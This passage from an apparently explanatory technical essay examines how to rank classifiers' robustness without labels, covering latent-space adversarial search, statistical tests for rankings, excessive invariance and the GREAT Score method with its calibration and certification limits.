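If classifiers are equally robust, each should have the farthest adversary on an equal share of the inputs. This chance level is half for two classifiers and one third for three. Of the three entailment classifiers, the TreeLSTM has a share of 0.66, twice the chance level, and the other two each have about half the chance level.

A different choice of sentences would be very unlikely to change the TreeLSTM's first place. Its adversary is the farthest of the three on 66% of sentences, so it is farther than each rival's on at least that many. With 1,260 independent sentences, 53% would be enough for significance at the 0.05 level in a sign test.

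Second place is much less certain. On the 66% of sentences where the TreeLSTM came first, we can't tell from the shares which of the other two came second. The LSTM might have beaten the embedding classifier on as few as 18% of all sentences or as many as 84%. Even on the sentences where one of these two came first, the result is unclear because the shares are rounded, and the p-value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.20. Nor can we rank them with confidence by their averages of 0.12 and 0.14, because Zhao and colleagues published these without standard errors. To settle the order, they would need to compare the two classifiers directly on all 1,260 sentences.

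The farthest share has another weakness when there are many candidates. Suppose a tester compares four almost identical copies of LeNet with the random forest. Each copy would get about a quarter of LeNet's 78 wins, a share of about 0.195, so the forest would rank first with its unchanged 0.22. The average distance doesn't have this problem because adding a classifier doesn't change the other columns.

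Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, found a similar fault in a common test that ranks all the classifiers on each data set and compares their average ranks. In one of their examples, classifiers A and B each win on 10 of 20 data sets, so a sign test shows no difference. When three other classifiers join the comparison, the difference between A and B becomes significant under the average-rank test. Benavoli and colleagues also tested real classifiers, comparing two versions of naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, alongside every pair of five others. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten pairs and not with the other three, although the two versions' own results never changed. They recommend comparing two classifiers at a time, with the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.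 The Wilcoxon test also ranks the differences by size, so it usually detects more, but it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically.

### What the sign test leaves out

A ranking could change if the tester drew different inputs, ran the search again, retrained the classifiers or used another generator. The sign test is designed to account for the choice of inputs, by showing whether LeNet would probably still win on another 100 digits of the same kind.

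The test also partly allows for randomness in the search. If two classifiers are equally robust and only luck in the sampling decides which gets the larger distance, each will win about half the time, which is what the test assumes. It can't detect an error that always favours the same classifier, such as when the search keeps missing one classifier's small pockets of adversaries. More inputs would then only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

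Repeating the search helps with both problems. Wang separates the noise in language model scores into data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from the model's varying answers to the same question. In the programming example, averaging repeated answers as well as pairing reduces the detectable difference from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. For latent distances, keeping the smallest result is better than averaging the results, because the search can only overestimate the distance. Each classifier must get the same number of searches, since extra searches can only lower the result.

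At the earlier estimate of $200 per digit, running five searches on each of 100 digits through a paid interface would cost $100,000 per classifier. A tester could instead repeat the search on a few inputs and check how often the winner changes. A tester could also try a stronger search on a classifier whose internals are available. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes a gradient-based search that found perceptually smaller changes than those Zhao and colleagues had presented. Comparing the two kinds of search on the same classifier and generator would show how much random sampling overestimates the smallest change needed.

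A post office choosing between two trained classifiers only needs to compare those two, so it can ignore how another training run might have turned out. But a researcher who concludes that TreeLSTMs are more robust than LSTMs is making a claim about two designs, and one trained copy of each is weak evidence for it.

Separately trained copies of the same model can differ greatly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the same language model 100 times on the same entailment data. On ordinary test sentences, the copies' accuracies ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences that tested whether the copies recognised that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A ranking based on how classifiers react to altered sentences could therefore depend heavily on which copy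 of each classifier is tested.

Changing only the random starting weights is not enough to measure this variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one part of the training process at a time on five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance in performance, and new starting weights usually caused less than half as much. They recommend varying as much as possible between runs. Ideally, each run would include a new search for the best training settings, but 100 such runs took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours when they reused the settings and varied everything else.

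They also suggest comparing two designs by the probability that a new copy of one beats a new copy of the other. They call a difference meaningful if it is statistically significant and this probability could plausibly exceed 0.75. In simulations with 50 runs per design, this rule produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful differences. Comparing a single run of each design raised these error rates to about 10% and 75%.

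The sign test doesn't account for the choice of generator. Zhao and colleagues used one generator for all the digit comparisons, so every distance depends on how that generator arranges its latent space. If it places thick and thin strokes far apart but upright and tilted ones close together, a classifier sensitive to tilt will look fragile. Another generator, trained on the same images from different starting weights, might arrange them differently and reverse the ranking. The tester can check this only by training several generators, each with its own inverter, and repeating the comparison, which takes more computing and more queries but no labels.

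### Intervals and corrections

A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference in average distance without any new queries. For the 100 digits, the steps would be:

1. Draw 100 images at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take both classifiers' distances for every image drawn, and calculate the difference between the two averages.
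3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

In the invented example with five digits, every difference is 0.3 or 0.4, so the average difference in every resample must lie between 0.3 and 0.4. The interval therefore excludes zero, although the two columns of distances overlap almost completely. For counts of wins and losses, Wang shows that the bootstrap and the sign test give practically the same answer, so the bootstrap is most useful for the average distance, where the size of the differences matters.

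The bootstrap can also account for variation between training runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples the trained copies of a model as well as the test inputs, so the interval reflects both sources of uncertainty. A tester could resample generators in the same way, but distances from different generators would first need a common scale, so it would be simpler to use win rates.

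With more than two classifiers, the tester also has to allow for the number of comparisons. K classifiers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is three for the entailment classifiers and 3,160 for the 80 digit classifiers. If all 80 were equally robust, testing every pair at the 0.05 level would produce about 158 false differences on average. Even with only four equally good models, uncorrected tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of Mandujano Reyes's simulations.

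The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For all pairs of 80 classifiers, the threshold becomes 0.05/3,160, or about 0.000016, and a classifier needs 72 wins in 100 instead of 61. LeNet's 78 wins would still pass. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false differences. With m comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the study of six language models by Mandujano Reyes, only three of the five apparent differences remained significant under either correction.

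The corrected tests can also show how certain each classifier's rank is. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes how to turn them into a range of possible ranks, and *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) builds similar ranges from pairwise comparisons on each task. A classifier's best possible rank is one plus the number of classifiers that are significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of classifiers minus the number that are significantly worse. Based on the published shares, the TreeLSTM ranks first, while the LSTM and the embedding classifier could each rank second or third.

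### Comparing whole rankings

Distances from two generators are on different scales, but a tester can still compare the orders they produce. Spearman's rank correlation is the usual measure:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²) / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of classifiers, and each d is the difference between a classifier's ranks in the two orders. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Suppose one generator ranks five classifiers A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, D, E. A and B have each moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With only five classifiers, this agreement is less impressive than it looks, because five of the 120 possible orders score 0.9 or higher and a random order would do so about 4% of the time. The coefficient also doesn't show where the two orders differ, and here the generators disagree about which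 classifier is best.

The same coefficient could compare the rankings by accuracy and by average distance for the 80 digit classifiers that Zhao and colleagues plotted. With 80 classifiers, a value above about 0.22 would be unlikely if the two rankings were unrelated. But a high value might come mostly from the difference between very weak and very good classifiers, which is easy to detect. A customer usually chooses among several good classifiers, so recalculating the coefficient for only the 20 most accurate would be more useful.

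## Does the ranking measure robustness, accuracy or the test itself?

If it takes a larger change to alter LeNet's answers than the random forest's, we can conclude that LeNet is more robust only if several conditions hold. The original answers must be right, and the correct label must stay the same until the classifier's answer changes. The latent distance must reflect how much the input has changed, and the search must come about equally close to the true minimum for every classifier. Each condition can fail, and some failures favour the worse classifier.

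### The ideal distance is finite

Let d*(x) be the latent distance from an input x to the nearest variant with a different correct label. Tramèr and colleagues define the same quantity for changes to pixels. If the classifier gets x right, and the search finds the exact minimum Δz, there are three cases:

| Distance to the flip | What it means |
|---|---|
| Δz < d* | The answer changed although the correct label had not: a robustness failure |
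| Δz = d* | The answer was right for every nearer variant |
| Δz > d* | The classifier kept its answer on at least one variant with a different correct label |

Suppose a handwritten 4 first turns into a 9 at distance d* = 1.3, and three classifiers change their answer from "4" to "9" at 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0. The ranking puts the classifier that changes at 2.0 first, although it wrongly answers "4" between 1.3 and 2.0. The best of the three is the one that changes at 1.3. A perfect classifier's average distance would equal the average d*, so a higher average is a sign of errors. A tester without labels doesn't know d*, so they can't tell when a larger distance stops being better.

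### Accuracy in place of robustness

Zhao and colleagues write that larger distances correspond to "stronger robustness, as is demonstrated by higher test accuracy". They conclude that the method can evaluate the accuracy of black-box classifiers, although they introduced it as a measure of robustness. They didn't compare the distances with a separate measure of robustness, such as accuracy on noisy images or resistance to a standard pixel attack.

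*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* reports that comparison. The researchers trained five classifiers to label photographs of faces as female or male. They then measured the average size of the smallest change that caused an error, in pixels and in latent space. Their search used gradients and labels, so it was stronger than a black-box search.

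| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on noisy photos | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| With added noise | 96.8% | 95.9% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| With varied copies of the photos | 96.5% | 48.2% | 0.0033 | 0.091 |
| Ordinary, cut short | 95.0% | 82.7% | 0.0037 | 0.080 |
| With noise and varied copies | 94.7% | 94.0% | 0.0135 | 0.083 |

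The latent distances rank the classifiers almost exactly by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Their correlation with the pixel distances is only 0.3, which means little with five classifiers. The ordinary classifier has the largest latent distance, although it is wrong on more than a fifth of the noisy photos and the runner-up is wrong on only 4%. The contrast is greater on a task of telling bedrooms from churches, where the classifier with the largest latent distance was right on 50.7% of noisy pictures, about chance.

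On handwritten digits, however, the latent and pixel measures agreed. Zhao and colleagues drew most of their evidence from digits, which may be the task where their inference works best.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, explain why latent distance tends to follow accuracy. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each one both through a generator and by altering pixels directly. As the classifiers became more accurate, attacks through the generator succeeded less often, but pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before, except against classifiers trained to resist them. A good generator produces images much like the test data, so misclassifying one is the kind of mistake that test accuracy already measures. Pixel attacks produce images unlike any in the test data, so test accuracy is a poor guide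 to how well a classifier resists them.

This also weakens the evidence from the 80 digit classifiers that Zhao and colleagues plotted. Those classifiers differed partly in their amount of training data, which Stutz and colleagues also varied. We would therefore expect distance to correlate strongly with accuracy across the 80 classifiers, even if distance measured nothing beyond accuracy.

A proxy for accuracy that needs no labels would still be useful, but it could lead a customer worried about attackers or poor cameras to choose the wrong classifier. A customer who only wants accuracy may not need it, since a few dozen labels are often enough to find a near-best model.

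Knowing each classifier's accuracy, perhaps from the vendor, doesn't fix the ranking either. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) counts an input as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong, if its answer flips within a given distance, or both. A tester can estimate the share of flips from unlabelled data, but the total failure rate also depends on how much the errors and flips overlap, which can't be measured without labels. Suppose two classifiers each read six scans, and both misread scans 1 and 2. One flips on scans 1 and 2, and the other on scans 2 and 3. Their error and flip rates are the same, but the first is right and stable on four scans and the second on only three. Ashtiani and colleagues prove the general point with a construction that has the same proportions.

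The overlap matters less for accurate classifiers. LeNet misclassifies 1.29% of test digits, so its share of failures can exceed its share of flips by at most 1.29 percentage points. The embedding classifier is wrong on 38% of sentences, so the difference could be as large as 38 points. This calculation treats every flip as a failure, so it assumes that no variant's true label has changed.

### Classifiers that miss real changes

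The post-office program that always returns "1" ranks first on every scan if the tester assigns the largest distance when a search finds no adversary. Anyone with labels would notice that the program is only about 10% accurate, but checking accuracy doesn't always reveal this problem. If 99% of payments are legitimate, a fraud detector that approves every payment is 99% accurate, and its output never changes.

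Real networks can have a milder form of this fault. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run in reverse. Its last layer contains scores for 1,000 categories and many other numbers that don't affect the answer. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The classifier's error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of standard networks of the time. A gradient-based search produced the same effect in an ordinary network.

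Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for using enough information to predict the label but not for using all the relevant information. In a simpler experiment, they trained a network to tell which of two nested spheres a point lay on. It reached 100% accuracy, but they could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

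Training a classifier to resist small changes can make it more likely than an undefended one to miss changes that alter the correct label, as Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues (2019) report in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect with six digit classifiers, each of which classified 99% of unaltered images correctly. They changed a small number of pixels in each image until people saw a different digit. The undefended classifier agreed with people on 80% of the altered images. The three classifiers that were most robust to such changes by the usual measure agreed on 47%, 38% and 27%.

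Those experiments altered pixels directly, so they don't show how much an over-invariant classifier would gain in a latent search. But a latent search also gives a higher score to a classifier that keeps its answer for longer, even when the correct answer has changed.

### Six altered sentences

Zhao and colleagues published three altered sentences, one per classifier, for each of the two entailment examples described earlier. The altered sentences show how these problems occur together. The originals were "The man is walking his dog" (contradiction) and "The man is lost in the woods" (neutral). The published labels cover only the originals, so the last column gives the most natural reading of each altered sentence.

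| Premise | Classifier | Altered sentence | Change of answer | Correct answer now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilling | Embedding | The man is walking by the dog | contradiction → entailment | contradiction |
| Grilling | LSTM | The person is walking a dog | contradiction → entailment | contradiction |
| Grilling | TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race | contradiction → neutral | contradiction, or neutral if this is another man |
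| Trees | Embedding | The man is lost at the woods | contradiction → neutral | neutral |
| Trees | LSTM | The man is crying in the woods | neutral → contradiction | neutral |
| Trees | TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed | neutral → contradiction | contradiction |

Both of the LSTM's flips are real failures, while the embedding classifier has one failure and one correction. The TreeLSTM's flips are harder to interpret. "A man is winning a race" is a different claim from "The man is walking his dog". If the right answer is still "contradiction", the TreeLSTM has made an ordinary mistake on a new sentence, which is weak evidence that its answer to the old one was unstable. In the other example, the TreeLSTM was right to change its answer, because a man walking among trees is not lost in a bed. Two published examples can't show how often this happens, but in both, the TreeLSTM's answer changed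 only once the search had produced a sentence that made a different claim from the original.

Zhao and colleagues reply that variants drift into another class only for classifiers that have withstood smaller changes. This defends the ranking when the weaker classifier changes its prediction before the correct label changes, and the stronger one keeps its prediction at least until the correct label changes. In the grilling example, the embedding classifier failed on a small rewording, while the search found no such failure for the TreeLSTM among similarly small rewordings. The TreeLSTM therefore deserves its higher rank, even if it is hard to judge whether its own changed prediction is an error.

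The reply doesn't help when both classifiers change their output only after the correct label has changed, because the one that changes later may be missing more of the meaningful differences. It also fails for the program that always returns "1". Zhao and colleagues knew which classifiers were better from their test accuracy, which requires labels. Without labels, a tester can't tell whether a classifier is withstanding harmless changes or overlooking important ones.

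Corrected errors are a smaller problem, at least for the digits. The random forest misclassifies 9.55% of test digits. Even if all of these flipped at distance zero, the forest's average over the rest would be about 1.37, still well below LeNet's 1.61. In the same worst case, the embedding classifier's average would rise from 0.12 to 0.19 and the LSTM's from 0.14 to 0.20. Both would still be below the TreeLSTM's 0.26, but the order of the embedding classifier and the LSTM would be as uncertain as before.

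### Errors that the test adds

A bad inverter can cause a larger error, because the measured distance is close to zero when the classifier's answer already changes on the unperturbed copy. Suppose this happened to the random forest on 23 of the 100 digits and never to LeNet. The forest's average over the other 77 would be 1.61, the same as LeNet's, and copying errors would explain the whole gap. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often it happened. A forest of five trees might well be sensitive to slight blurring, since each tree decides by comparing individual pixels with fixed thresholds.

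The tester owns the generator, so they can use its gradients to reduce these errors even when the classifier is a black box. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the inverter's vector so that the generator reproduced the image more closely also improved the adversaries.

The generator has limits too. If it never produces a 7 with a bar through the stem, the test won't penalise a classifier that always misreads barred sevens. It can also produce images that no camera or pen would. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* reports visible flaws in about half of the smallest changes to the face photos under one setting. On digits, the search went far enough to reach parts of the latent space where the generator had not been trained to work. The classifier's label may flip there because of the generator's faults. The researchers got better pictures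 by moving each vector towards the centre of the latent space before starting the search.

Latent distance is also an imperfect measure of visible change. In the same experiments, fooling the classifiers trained with noise took no larger latent changes than fooling the others, but the resulting pictures differed more from the originals, both in their pixels and to the eye. No generator removes this problem entirely, because a distance that always agreed with the labels would amount to a perfect classifier. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, anyone with such a distance could label a new input by copying its nearest neighbour's label.

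Finally, the search may work better on some classifiers than on others. Suya and colleagues explain that attacks that estimate gradients from queries tend to find smaller changes on neural networks, but make little sense for classifiers without gradients. If a tester used such an attack to compare LeNet with a random forest, the forest might look robust because the attack was unsuited to it. Random sampling works on both, but how much it overestimates the distance depends on the shape of each classifier's boundary.

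Measured robustness also depends on how well the attack is coded. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which compares 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks. AttackBench runs every attack on a network with the same query budget and records the best result at each size of change to the input. Each attack is then scored from 0 to 100%, where 100% means it matched the best result at every size. One popular attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another on the same collection of small photographs. A developer who relied on the weaker version would have greatly overestimated the networks' robustness.

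Using the same code for every classifier avoids that mistake, but the score can still differ between classifiers. AttackBench therefore calculates the score separately for each network before averaging. For a latent ranking, the separate scores matter more than the average. If a search comes within 5% of the best known distance for one classifier but only within 40% for another, their order may be due to the search rather than their robustness.

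### What queries can settle

More queries would help, but only up to a point. Ashtiani and colleagues asked when a tester can use queries alone to establish whether a classifier's answer changes anywhere within a given distance of an input. For example, suppose a classifier separates points on a plane with a straight line, and the allowed changes to an input form a diamond around it. Any line that cuts the diamond separates at least one corner from the centre, so querying the input and the four corners is enough.

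If the allowed changes form a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because the line may pass so close to the edge that the tester can't tell whether it cuts the disc. But if the disc has a radius of 1 and the tester accepts counting some flips at distances up to 1.01, querying the centre and the corners of a 23-sided polygon drawn around the disc is enough.

These guarantees depend on knowing that the boundary is straight. Ashtiani and colleagues also consider classifiers that give one answer everywhere except at a single point. No number of queries can rule out such a point near the input, even with tolerance, because it could be anywhere the tester hasn't looked. Someone testing a black box usually knows nothing about the boundary's shape, so they can't rule out such a point either.

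If none of 5,000 random vectors in a shell changes the answer, the tester can still be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of the vectors in that shell would. With the 100 samples per shell that Zhao and colleagues used for sentences, that limit rises to 3%. A tester could also rank classifiers by the share of random variants at a fixed distance that change the answer. This would avoid the search problem but measure robustness to typical changes instead of the worst ones.

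### Checks that need no labels

A tester can detect several of these faults before trusting a ranking:

- **Add a dummy.** Include a program that always gives the same answer. If it comes first, the scoring rewards classifiers that never change their answer. It also helps to count how often each real classifier gives each answer, because one that says "1" far more often than its rivals may be partly constant.
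- **Query the copies.** Filter the inputs by their unperturbed reconstructions, as described earlier, and report how many inputs each classifier failed.
- **Measure the adversaries' vectors.** A vector of 64 normally distributed numbers is nearly always between 6 and 10 units long. An adversary with a much longer vector comes from a region where the generator had little or no training.
- **Raise the budget.** *RobustBlack* (2024) describes a test of whether a network trained to resist attack only looked robust because the black-box attacks had too few resources. Even with four times the budget, two attacks did worse against it than they did against an ordinary network with the standard budget. A tester can do the same with the apparent winner of a latent ranking. If its distances fall below the runner-up's, the original search was too weak.
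- **Use a different search.** Run two searches that work in different ways and keep the smaller distance for each input. If one of them is consistently worse on a particular classifier, don't rely on it for the ranking.
- **Exchange the adversaries.** Send each classifier's adversaries to the others. If LeNet's adversary also makes the forest switch to the same new digit, the generator may well have drawn that digit. This is only a hint, because classifiers can share mistakes, but for two classifiers and 100 images it takes just 200 queries.

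Except for the dummy and the answer counts, these checks are meant to detect errors in the distances. To find a classifier that misses real changes, the tester needs alterations that should change the answer, and a simple rule can sometimes supply them. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a classifier that answers "6" for a scan should usually answer "9" when the scan is turned upside down. If it still answers "6", its large latent distances are not a reason to trust it.

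## What do other scores computed on generated images measure?

The latent-distance search takes a lot of computation and, without labels, can give a high score to a classifier that misses real changes. Two methods from 2023 also test classifiers on generated images, but they attach a label to each image. With GREAT Score, the tester generates an image of a chosen class and uses that class as the label. With Foundation Model-oriented Robustness, the tester alters a labelled photograph and uses other AI models to check that it still shows the same thing.

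### One query per image

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use a class-conditional generator, which draws an image of whatever class the tester requests. The procedure is short:

1. Pick a class c and a latent vector z at random, and generate an image G(z) of that class.
2. Send the image to the classifier once and record its confidence in every class.
3. Calculate g = √(π/2) × max(confidence in c − highest confidence in any other class, 0).
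4. Repeat for a few hundred images and average the values of g.

Suppose the tester requests an image of a cat, and the classifier returns 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", its second choice. The gap is 0.5, so g is about 0.63. If "dog" had the higher confidence, the image would count as an error and g would be 0. The gap can't exceed 1, so the highest possible score is √(π/2), or about 1.25.

The tester needs access to the classifier's scores, because the predicted class alone doesn't give the size of the gap. Nobody has to label the images, but the requested class only substitutes for a label. If the generator draws a dog when the tester requests a cat, a classifier that correctly answers "dog" gets 0. Li and colleagues consider ambiguous images outside the method's scope, though they found that better generators produced rankings closer to RobustBench's.

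At $0.001 a query, a score based on 500 images costs 50 cents, compared with $200 or more for a latent search on a single digit. The score costs so little because the tester never alters an image. It is the classifier's average lead for the requested class, so by itself it measures confident accuracy. Its link to robustness depends on a theorem by Li and colleagues, by which the score is a lower bound on the average size, over generated images, of the smallest pixel change that causes an error.

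### Agreement with RobustBench

Li and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, all trained to resist attack, on 500 generated images. They also ran AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, on the same images.

| Rankings of the 17 classifiers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 |
| Calibrated GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.37 |
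| Calibrated GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.69 |
| RobustBench and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.73 |

The figure of 0.66 seems to come from real photographs, since the published scores for 500 real test images give exactly 0.66, while those for generated images give 0.62. The agreement with RobustBench therefore doesn't depend on using generated images.

The figure of 0.73 shows how much a ranking can change when only the images differ. All 17 classifiers withstood AutoAttack more often on generated images than on RobustBench's real ones. The gain was 5 to 7 percentage points for the three classifiers whose training included extra images from outside CIFAR-10, and at least 10 points for the other 14. Those 14 probably gained more because the generator was also trained on CIFAR-10, so its images resembled their training images. Testing on generated images can therefore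 favour classifiers that share the generator's training data.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared five classifiers. Their text gives a correlation of 0.8 with RobustBench, but a table caption gives 0.9. We can recompute it from the published scores:

| Classifier | RobustBench accuracy | GREAT Score | Ranks | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans1 | 38.14% | 0.504 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Trans2 | 34.96% | 0.443 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
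| LIBRARY | 29.22% | 0.449 | 3 and 2 | 1 |
| Fast | 26.24% | 0.273 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| Trans3 | 25.32% | 0.275 | 5 and 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, and the text is right. A random order of five classifiers would give a correlation at least this high about 7% of the time. The two rankings also concern different kinds of change, since RobustBench limits how much any single pixel in an ImageNet image may change, while the theorem is about the total change across all pixels.

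### What 500 images can establish

Li and colleagues give a formula for the number of images needed. To be within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ, a tester needs

n ≥ 32e × ln(2/δ) / ε²

where e is 2.718. With n = 500 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the guaranteed error is

ε = √(32 × 2.718 × 3.689 / 500) ≈ 0.80

The uncalibrated scores of the 17 classifiers run from 0.112 to 0.583, a spread of 0.47, so this formula can't separate even the best from the worst. The proof also leaves out the factor √(π/2) "for simplicity", and restoring it makes the error about 1.0 on a scale that ends at 1.25.

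Fortunately, the formula is much looser than it needs to be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded numbers, gives

ε = √(π/2) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) ≈ 0.08

for the same 500 images. That is enough to separate the strongest classifiers from the weakest, but the five highest scores lie within 0.08 of one another. On ImageNet, the gaps of 0.006 and 0.002 that put two pairs in the wrong order are far too small to mean anything. Comparing classifiers on the same images would narrow the error, as it does for latent distances.

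### Confidence has no common scale

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax converts the raw scores into confidences that add up to 1. If a two-class classifier has raw scores of 2 and 1, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.27, and g is 0.58. If its developer multiplies all raw scores by 3, the confidences become 0.95 and 0.05, and g rises to 1.13. The classifier still gives the same answer to every input, so its robustness hasn't changed.

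*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) defines the property that would make such gaps informative. A classifier is margin-consistent if inputs with larger gaps between raw scores are always farther from the point where the answer changes. But this property only allows us to rank inputs for a single classifier, because two margin-consistent classifiers can have very different gaps at the same distance. It is safer to measure the relationship for each classifier, as *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) does by fitting a line that relates the gaps to the measured risk of failure on generated samples.

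The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Three classifiers trained with a method called RATIO rank 1st, 2nd and 4th by uncalibrated GREAT Score, but 7th, 13th and 5th on RobustBench. Their training may simply have made them more confident.

Li and colleagues address this with calibration. They run the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to find small changes that cause errors, on every generated image. They divide all raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into confidences, and choose the temperature at which the GREAT Score ranking best matches the attack's. They tried four ways of converting raw scores and adopted the one that correlated best with RobustBench (0.90).

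Calibration makes the method much less appealing for black-box testing. The attack it relies on needs gradients, and a tester who has already attacked every classifier could rank them by the results. That ranking has a correlation of 0.75 with RobustBench, calculated from the published figures. The calibrated score correlates more strongly with RobustBench than the attack results Li and colleagues fitted it to, perhaps partly because they picked the best of four conversions.

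Commercial services present a further obstacle because many return only softmax confidences. For CIFAR-10, both the uncalibrated and the calibrated scores start with a sigmoid, which converts each raw score separately into a number between 0 and 1. Adding 5 to every raw score changes every sigmoid output but leaves the softmax confidences the same, so a tester can't calculate the sigmoid outputs from the confidences. When Li and colleagues used softmax with a temperature on CIFAR-10, the correlation with RobustBench was −0.50, so the ranking was closer to backwards than to correct. Softmax did work on the five ImageNet classifiers, but a tester with a new set of black boxes wouldn't know whether it would work on them.

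Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, calibrate without attacks by choosing the temperature at which the scores best match the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images. They report correlations with RobustBench of 0.87 for the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 1.0 for the five on ImageNet. This calibration needs much less computation, but it deliberately makes the scores follow accuracy more closely. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes more robust classifiers are also more accurate, which may hold only among classifiers trained in similar ways. The assumption would fail in a comparison that included ordinary classifiers, which are more accurate but less robust.

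Their other addition, splitting the score by class, is more useful to a buyer. They find that "cat" is the weakest class for 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers. One classifier with an average of 0.49 scores 0.65 on cars and 0.22 on cats. Comparing classes within one classifier avoids some of the problems of comparing different classifiers, because the classes share the same raw-score scale.

### What the certificate covers

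Li and colleagues call their score certified, meaning that no attack could cause errors with smaller changes on average. Their proof starts from a correct fact about smoothing. Any function with values between 0 and 1 can be smoothed by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its input and averaging the outputs. Moving the input by a distance d then changes the average by at most √(2/π) × d. The factor √(π/2) in the score is the reciprocal of √(2/π).

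The only noise in GREAT Score is the generator's random vector z, so the smoothing fact limits how much the average gap can change when every latent vector shifts by the same amount. But the proof applies this limit to a change δ in the pixels of the image, G(z) + δ. That step doesn't follow, because GREAT Score adds no noise to the pixels. The argument supports a statement about an average over latent noise, but doesn't certify the classifier that the tester queries.

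An example shows that the theorem can't hold for every classifier. Suppose that each image is one pixel with a brightness between 0 and 1. The generator draws "dark" images at 0.49 and "light" ones at 0.51, and the classifier answers "dark" below 0.5 and "light" above it, always with full confidence. Every gap is 1, so the GREAT Score is 1.25. The theorem then implies that causing an error requires a change in brightness of at least 1.25 on average, but a change of slightly more than 0.01 is enough, and no change can exceed 1.

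The experiments don't reveal this fault. For each of the 17 classifiers, the average score was lower than the average change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed. But all 17 classifiers were trained to resist attack, and the attack needed an average change of at least 1.08 on each. An ordinary classifier can be highly confident and still give a different answer after a much smaller change.

A tester can get a valid certificate through queries alone, but has to add noise to the image itself. In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label becomes the output. Two similar images have largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so a small change can't shift the vote by much. The guarantee covers this voting version of the classifier, not the original. Computing it usually takes about 2,000 queries per image.

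*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the number of queries by replacing most of the voting with a simpler check, such as a confidence threshold, set using a sample of unlabelled images. On ImageNet, the method needs 51 queries per image, 50 to choose the answer and one to certify it. It certifies 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full procedure, and its guarantee holds only on average. In this experiment, at most 5% of future inputs should pass the check even though an attacker has changed the answer. A tester could compare classifiers by the share of images certified, without labels and for about 5 cents an image, but the result would describe the noisy versions of the classifiers, not the services as sold.

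### Six face-recognition services

Li and colleagues also used GREAT Score to audit six systems that classify faces as male or female. They generated 500 faces for each of four groups and computed the score from the confidences the systems returned.

| System | Old | Young | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaFace | 0.950 | 0.662 | 0.547 | 0.973 |
| Inferdo | 0.707 | 0.487 | 0.458 | 0.669 |
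| Arsa-Technology | 1.033 | 0.958 | 0.739 | 1.082 |
| DeepFace | 0.979 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
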